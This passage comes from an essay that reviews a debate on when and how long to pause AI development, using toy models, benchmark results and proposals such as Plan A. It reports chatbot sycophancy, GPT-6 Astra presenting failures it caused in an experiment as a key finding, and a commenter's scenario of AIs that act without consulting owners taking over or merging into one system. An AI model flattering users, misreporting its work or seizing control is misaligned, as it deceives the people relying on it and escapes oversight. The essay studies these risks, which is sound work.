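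Will Aldred, who had asked Dai about plan B, agreed that a pause would be better but described a bolder position, that people should hand philosophical questions over to AI completely. On this view, if AI systems match the best human philosophers on today's questions, there is no special reason to expect them to go wrong on new ones more often than humans would. The people who would otherwise make the decisions are also far from the best human philosophers, and Aldred thought it arguable that Claude already reasoned better about philosophy than the American president or Elon Musk. Dai replied that AI systems might tell different people very different things, and wondered what Grok, made by Musk's company, was telling Musk about philosophy.

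Dai has warned for years that AI could be worse at philosophy and long-range strategy than at other things. Training needs either huge amounts of data or feedback that is fast and easy to get, and these fields have neither. AI could even slow progress in them if it is better at producing plausible arguments, or at persuading people that their bad ideas are good, than at finding the truth. Dai pointed to reports of sycophancy, in which chatbots flatter their users, and of "AI psychosis", in which users lose touch with reality.

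Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who wrote two essays with MacAskill on how to improve the long-term future, partly agrees. Answering another question in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he saw no strong reason why an AI could not reason morally as humans do. But he thought it reasonable to worry that AI would learn something closer to telling people what they want to hear. A skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of answers that everyone accepts as correct, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like.

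Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, was more hopeful. He said in the same thread that science has to wait for experiments while the only input to philosophy is thinking, so he expected AI to speed up philosophy more than science, though less than mathematics or coding. Dai had similarly told Aldred that AI might plausibly accelerate philosophy and strategy far more than science and technology. This is consistent with Dai's warning, because philosophers who don't have to wait for experiments also can't rely on them to reveal mistakes. Davidson accepted that AI would bring no speed-up if it couldn't do philosophy properly, but thought that AI systems had been "pretty good" at these skills so far.

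### How AI does when answers are hard to check

AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model a record 170 for mathematics on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The model scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

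The same two models did less well at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from Epoch's own work and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that need judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low text limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

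Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last weakness is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to use AI to judge philosophy, because a judge needs to recognise better work.

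Even when results are easy to check, AI seems weak at originality, which philosophy needs a lot of. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. Anyone can measure how well such a technique works, and the agents had thousands of dollars of computing time for experiments. Their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

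The evidence on strategy is mixed and changing quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. In Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, Epoch AI at first found little sign that models learned from repeated play. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have scored above the median human on average.

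But games give a clear score within hours. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a slower test from four projects, each representing several weeks of work in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks. Anthropic has released two stronger versions since, so the figure is probably out of date.

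These results support Dai's claim that AI is uneven in roughly the way he feared. They don't show that the gap will last, and the game results suggest that parts of it can close within months. None of the tests measures philosophy or what Dai calls "grand strategy" (strategy at the highest level). Hong and colleagues can grade a chart because people at Epoch know what a good chart looks like. Even if AI reaches human level on every task that people can grade, we may still not know how good it is at metaphilosophy.

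### Pausing now or pausing later

Dai had opened the discussion with Moorhouse by asking why MacAskill, who thinks humanity will probably miss most of the future's value even if it survives, wants to pause later rather than immediately. Many of the chances to improve the future arise early in the AI transition, when few people are working on them, and without a pause those chances will be lost for good. Dai suggested using the time to study metaphilosophy, spread MacAskill's ideas, and look for safe ways to build AI that wants to do good while remaining uncertain about what is good. The first human-level AI systems might then be competent moral advisers instead of flatterers.

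Davidson replied that he thought a pause would be much more beneficial in each of Dai's examples, "plausibly by 10x", once AI was capable enough to help significantly. Given a choice between an international pause now and one in two years, he would take the later one. He called these views very tentative. He still supported efforts to bring a pause closer, because the world was very far from having one and might well need it in two years.

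In Dai's four-problem example, a one-year pause raises the chance of success from 6.3% to 8.1%, or to 31.6% if AI makes work on every problem ten times faster. If AI speeds up work on only three of the problems, the chance still reaches 22.5%, so Davidson's case for waiting holds even if AI can't help with one important problem. But even a ten-year pause would then raise the chance only to 75%, and almost all the remaining risk would come from that problem. Someone who accepts Davidson's view on timing may therefore still want the later pause to be long.

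Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause would set a precedent and create the institutions for a later one. If the early pause lasted until people had learned to build aligned AI that was competent at philosophy and strategy, the AI available in the next pause would be far more useful. Without an early pause, Dai expected the later one to begin with AI that speeds up science, coding and the manipulation of humans much more than it speeds up work on the subjects that matter most. Dai accepted that if the world has the willpower for only one short pause, the best time for it is unclear.

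Davidson had been thinking of pauses as something people have "limited chips" to spend on. He agreed that a pause today might make another more likely, but thought it might make another less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. He thought a pause shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He also doubted that today's AI was capable enough for anyone to build the philosophically competent systems Dai had in mind. For the same total delay, he would rather slow development than stop it, so that researchers could deal with alignment problems as they appeared.

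The worry about a fruitless pause is an especially serious problem for Dai's position. If success depends on solving all of several problems, a short early pause will usually end with some of them unsolved and little to show the public. Dai proposes continuing the pause until people have learned to build trustworthy AI advisers. This would give the public a visible result, but only if governments agree to a pause with no fixed end.

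A later pause may also be harder to get. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. Such a system would be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists would fight hard against stopping. It could also speed up work on more powerful AI, probably more than it helped safety, because gains in ability are easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, secret research would be much harder to catch. By then, AI might also have changed society so much that plans made today would no longer work.

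Dickens had another argument, mainly about companies that pause on their own. Some people want the most responsible developer to stay ahead, then use its lead to work on safety at the last minute. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* had earlier called this the "surgical pause", and warned that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how large the lead is. Dickens doubts that the company would judge the moment rationally. Pausing would certainly cost it profits, while the danger of continuing would be uncertain, so its leaders would be under great pressure to believe they could continue a little longer.

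Dickens acknowledged one important counterargument, that the public already dislikes AI and, if it takes people's jobs, may demand a pause strongly enough to outweigh the money to be made. He hoped this would happen, but didn't think it was a reason to wait. His other arguments seem better as reasons to prepare early than as proof that a late pause is impossible, since a treaty and an inspection system could be ready before anyone used them.

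The two dates may also be closer together than they seem in the debate. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" an AGI, which he defined as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model was still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, and his definition is less demanding than Dickens's because it leaves out most actual jobs. Dickens had already said that by the time governments agree to pause as soon as possible, AI might have reached human level anyway.

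## What decides between them: shared causes, size of loss and the cost of waiting

Dai's four-problem example assumes that the problems are independent, that failing at any one ruins everything, and that waiting does no harm. MacAskill could accept Dai's mathematics and still reject all three assumptions. Neither has calculated how much these assumptions matter, so the extensions of the example below are not theirs.

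### Whether the problems share a cause

If a single discovery would solve all four problems, and none can be solved without it, they are effectively one problem. The success curve is then Dai's f, where returns diminish from the start. Someone who thinks this case is as likely as full independence should expect the first three decades to add 25, 20 and 12 percentage points to the chance of success, with no period of increasing returns. Someone who thinks independence is three times as likely can still expect increasing returns for about eight years.

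The commenter on *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* wanted simple remedies that each remove several risks, because a separate fix for every item looked like overfitting, or matching a model so closely to known data that it fails on anything new. Shared remedies would also change the value of a pause. In Dai's example, two remedies that each solved two problems would be enough to make the pause's returns diminish from the start.

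A commenter on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026), a post about the dangers that remain once people know how to align AI, made a more ambitious version of this argument and argued that all of those dangers reduce to one power struggle. An AI that has to check with its owner will lose to one that acts on its owner's values without asking, so owners will end up building the second kind. If one such AI is far ahead, it takes over. If several are about equal, they strike a bargain and act as one. Either way, a single system carries out what some group of people would want on reflection. The commenter concluded that this solves animal suffering, unemployment and coups for those people, because the AI cares about whatever they care about, and leaves only the struggle over whose values go in.

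The post's author found most of these steps reasonable, but thought good people had almost no chance of winning such a struggle. Dai repeated his warning that AI may be bad at philosophy, in which case it could misjudge what its owners would want on reflection. If Dai is right, at least two separate problems remain, one political and one philosophical.

In July 2026 Dai called the human and AI safety problems "interlocking", but problems can interlock without sharing a solution. If people need the answer to one before they can start on the next, the delays add up. Suppose that nobody has solved any of the four problems when the pause begins, and that a problem under study has an even chance of being solved within ten years. If people can work on all four at once, the chance of having solved them all rises at an increasing rate (the success curve is convex) for the first 20 years, compared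 with 43 years if each problem has to wait for the one before. At least one of Dai's examples may have to wait like this, since a defence against AI persuasion may need metaphilosophy first.

### How much one failure costs

A failure may also cost less than everything. Let L be the fraction of the future's remaining value that each failure destroys, and let q again be the chance that any given problem is unsolved. With N independent problems, the expected value of the future, as a share of the best possible, is

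(1 − Lq)^N,

and the curve is convex only while N × L × q is greater than one. The table applies this to Dai's four problems, with gains in percentage points.

| Cost of each failure | Convex stretch | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 years | 25.4 | 27.0 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.5 years | 26.9 | 26.0 | 17.3 |
| 75% | 5.8 years | 28.3 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| 50% | None | 27.0 | 18.6 | 10.8 |

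Dai's conclusion therefore needs failures that cost well over half of what is at stake, or else more than four problems.

MacAskill and Dai disagree about pauses, but their views on the size of the loss are closer. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) holds that the future could lose most of its value through one flaw, even if the world seemed wonderful to everyone in it. He and Fin Moorhouse make the case in one of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia*, by imagining a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live as they like, without war, on a restored Earth. These people might still own digital minds. They might keep to one solar system when a galaxy of flourishing lives would have been billions of times better. Or their descendants might fill the galaxy with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be superb on some theories of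 wellbeing and nearly worthless on others.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, so a very low score on any one of them makes the total low. Their toy model has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future has only about 3% of the maximum value.

They don't apply this model to pauses, but it can be. If a pause halves each factor's average shortfall every ten years, as in Dai's function, the first three decades gain 20.6, 27.6 and 21.1 points, and the curve is convex for the first 13 years. So MacAskill's picture of the future, combined with Dai's rate of progress, produces the convex shape that MacAskill doubts. The curve can start out convex even when each loss is partial, if there are enough losses.

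However, *No Easy Eutopia* only covers how narrow the target is. It leaves whether people would deliberately steer towards a near-best future to another essay, so it is better evidence for a high L than for a high q. L also depends on ethics. On an "easygoing" view, freedom and abundance are enough for a mostly great future, and few failures would lose much of its value. The essay concludes that most plausible moral views are "fussy", including the view that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. On that view, a near-best future must use almost all available resources in a very specific way.

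AI may also go badly without any single fatal mistake. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, reviews several ways that AI could go very badly and picks a "hot mess" as the most likely, in which many factors combine and nobody can point to one cause. Even then, if there were 35 independent problems, each with a 50% chance of destroying a tenth of the remaining value, N × L × q would equal 1.75, which is enough to make the curve convex at first.

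### Several logarithms at once

The calculations so far use Dai's function. MacAskill prefers a logarithm. With his function, when people must solve several problems, later doublings of the intelligence explosion's length can add more to the chance of success than earlier ones. Suppose each problem has no chance of being solved if the explosion lasts one month, and that the chance rises by 10 percentage points each time its length doubles. With four independent problems, stretching the explosion from 6 months to 12 adds 1.2 points to the chance of solving all four, and stretching it from ten years to twenty adds 16.3.

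This contradicts MacAskill's claim that the first extension is worth at least as much as the second. But his practical advice is still partly right, because the shorter extension gains more per year, 2.4 points compared with 1.6. If every month of delay has equal drawbacks, the early months are more worthwhile.

The curve is convex for the first 20 months and concave after that. In general, the convex stretch ends when the explosion has lasted e^(N−1) times its minimum length, so each extra problem makes the stretch about 2.7 times as long. With six problems it lasts about twelve years. With eight it lasts 85 years, by which time people are certain to have solved everything. Using a logarithm for each problem can therefore lead to Dai's conclusion if there are enough separate problems.

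### What waiting costs

A pause also has a downside, because people would die while they wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long written about existential risk, counts these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. These people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of AI killing everyone was below 97%.

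Waiting makes AI safer, but some people die before it arrives. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)),

where p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

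| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Under the formula, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still high. If risk falls by 10% a year, it comes as soon as the chance of catastrophe is down to about 19%. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. The best pause from that point ranges from zero to 6.3 years, and is often only months. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

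A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation may be technically correct but assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström did take the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view and so worth studying separately. This restriction is decisive for the dispute between Dai and MacAskill, because most of the value they are worried about would belong to people who don't exist yet.

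Bostrom also treats AI risk as one quantity that shrinks by a fixed proportion each year, so each further year of waiting removes less risk. Replacing that assumption with Dai's f makes the best wait 9.6 years, and using f^4 makes it 26.5 years, even though the model still counts only people alive today. This comparison is too harsh because it treats every failure as fatal, when many of Dai's risks would leave present people alive and comfortable.

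For humanity as a whole, the main risk of waiting is that something else ruins the future first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that people should deploy AI once the yearly proportional improvement in its safety falls to the level of this background risk. Binder was surprised at how easily it could become rational to accept a few percent of AI risk.

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best pause in Dai's example lasts 71 years with four problems and 51 years with one. If the risk is 1% a year, those figures fall to 38 and 20 years. A concave curve can justify a very long pause when waiting adds little risk. People who accept MacAskill's view of the curve's shape can still want a pause of decades, but they lose less than Dai expects if it ends early.

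### Whether a long pause is possible

A company ahead of its rivals can pause for as long as its lead lasts, but Bostrom puts today's leads at a few months at most. A longer pause needs governments, and he lists many ways their involvement could backfire. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military and make a coup easier. The system that enforces a pause could turn totalitarian. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban.

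In several of these cases, a measure against one AI risk makes another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes the main conflict as control versus distribution. Limiting advanced AI to a few trusted parties makes misuse harder but concentrates power, and giving it to everyone does the reverse.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* describes a similar conflict in the design of superintelligence. If its values are fixed, people must get moral philosophy right before building it, but if its operators can change its values, the first person to control it could take over the world. As a compromise, a commenter proposed an AI that accepts changes only through a legitimate process in which many parties have to agree. The post's author doubted that anyone knows how to specify this, and feared that a slightly wrong specification would lock in a bad future.

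More time helps with such conflicts only if there is a remedy that doesn't make something else worse. If there is no way to prevent misuse without concentrating power, the chance of success levels off below 100%, however long the pause lasts.

The post's author still concludes that a pause is the best response, because it gives people more time for every problem at once. The author expects a pause to be easier to achieve than solving all the problems quickly, but isn't certain that campaigning for a pause is the best use of money. The author thinks working directly on AI-enabled totalitarianism might be better if it were the only problem left. This reasoning is close to Dai's and depends just as heavily on the number of separate problems.

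The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, the co-author of Dai's 2019 list, has published a detailed proposal for a long slowdown, called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) proposes that the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI ability, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or billions of AIs at that level would work under heavy guard on alignment and other problems, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

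*Introducing Plan A* also gives reasons not to take fifty years. Arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted only a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China or the United States might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could be enough to build a dangerous AI in somewhat over a decade. Cheating also gets easier as hardware and algorithms improve. The danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics accumulates over time.

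The chance of collapse reduces the value of the later years of a planned pause, because the pause may end before they arrive. In Dai's four-problem example, if the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the period in which each added year is worth more than the last shrinks from ten years to about four and a half. At 13% a year or more, that period disappears, and each extra planned year is worth less than the one before. Dai's case for a long pause therefore requires a durable agreement as well as separate problems.

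Plan A also relies on the AI assistance that Dai distrusts. Kokotajlo said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans to solve alignment alone, but that a billion aligned AIs thinking a hundred times faster might do it in a few years. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely. Many of the philosophical questions would be left for superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* argues that people could safely delay superintelligence until 2100 if necessary, once AIs trustworthy enough to guard the nuclear weapons had removed most of the dangers of waiting.

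Governments and leading AI companies have not agreed to a pause of this kind. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance of such a pause, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.
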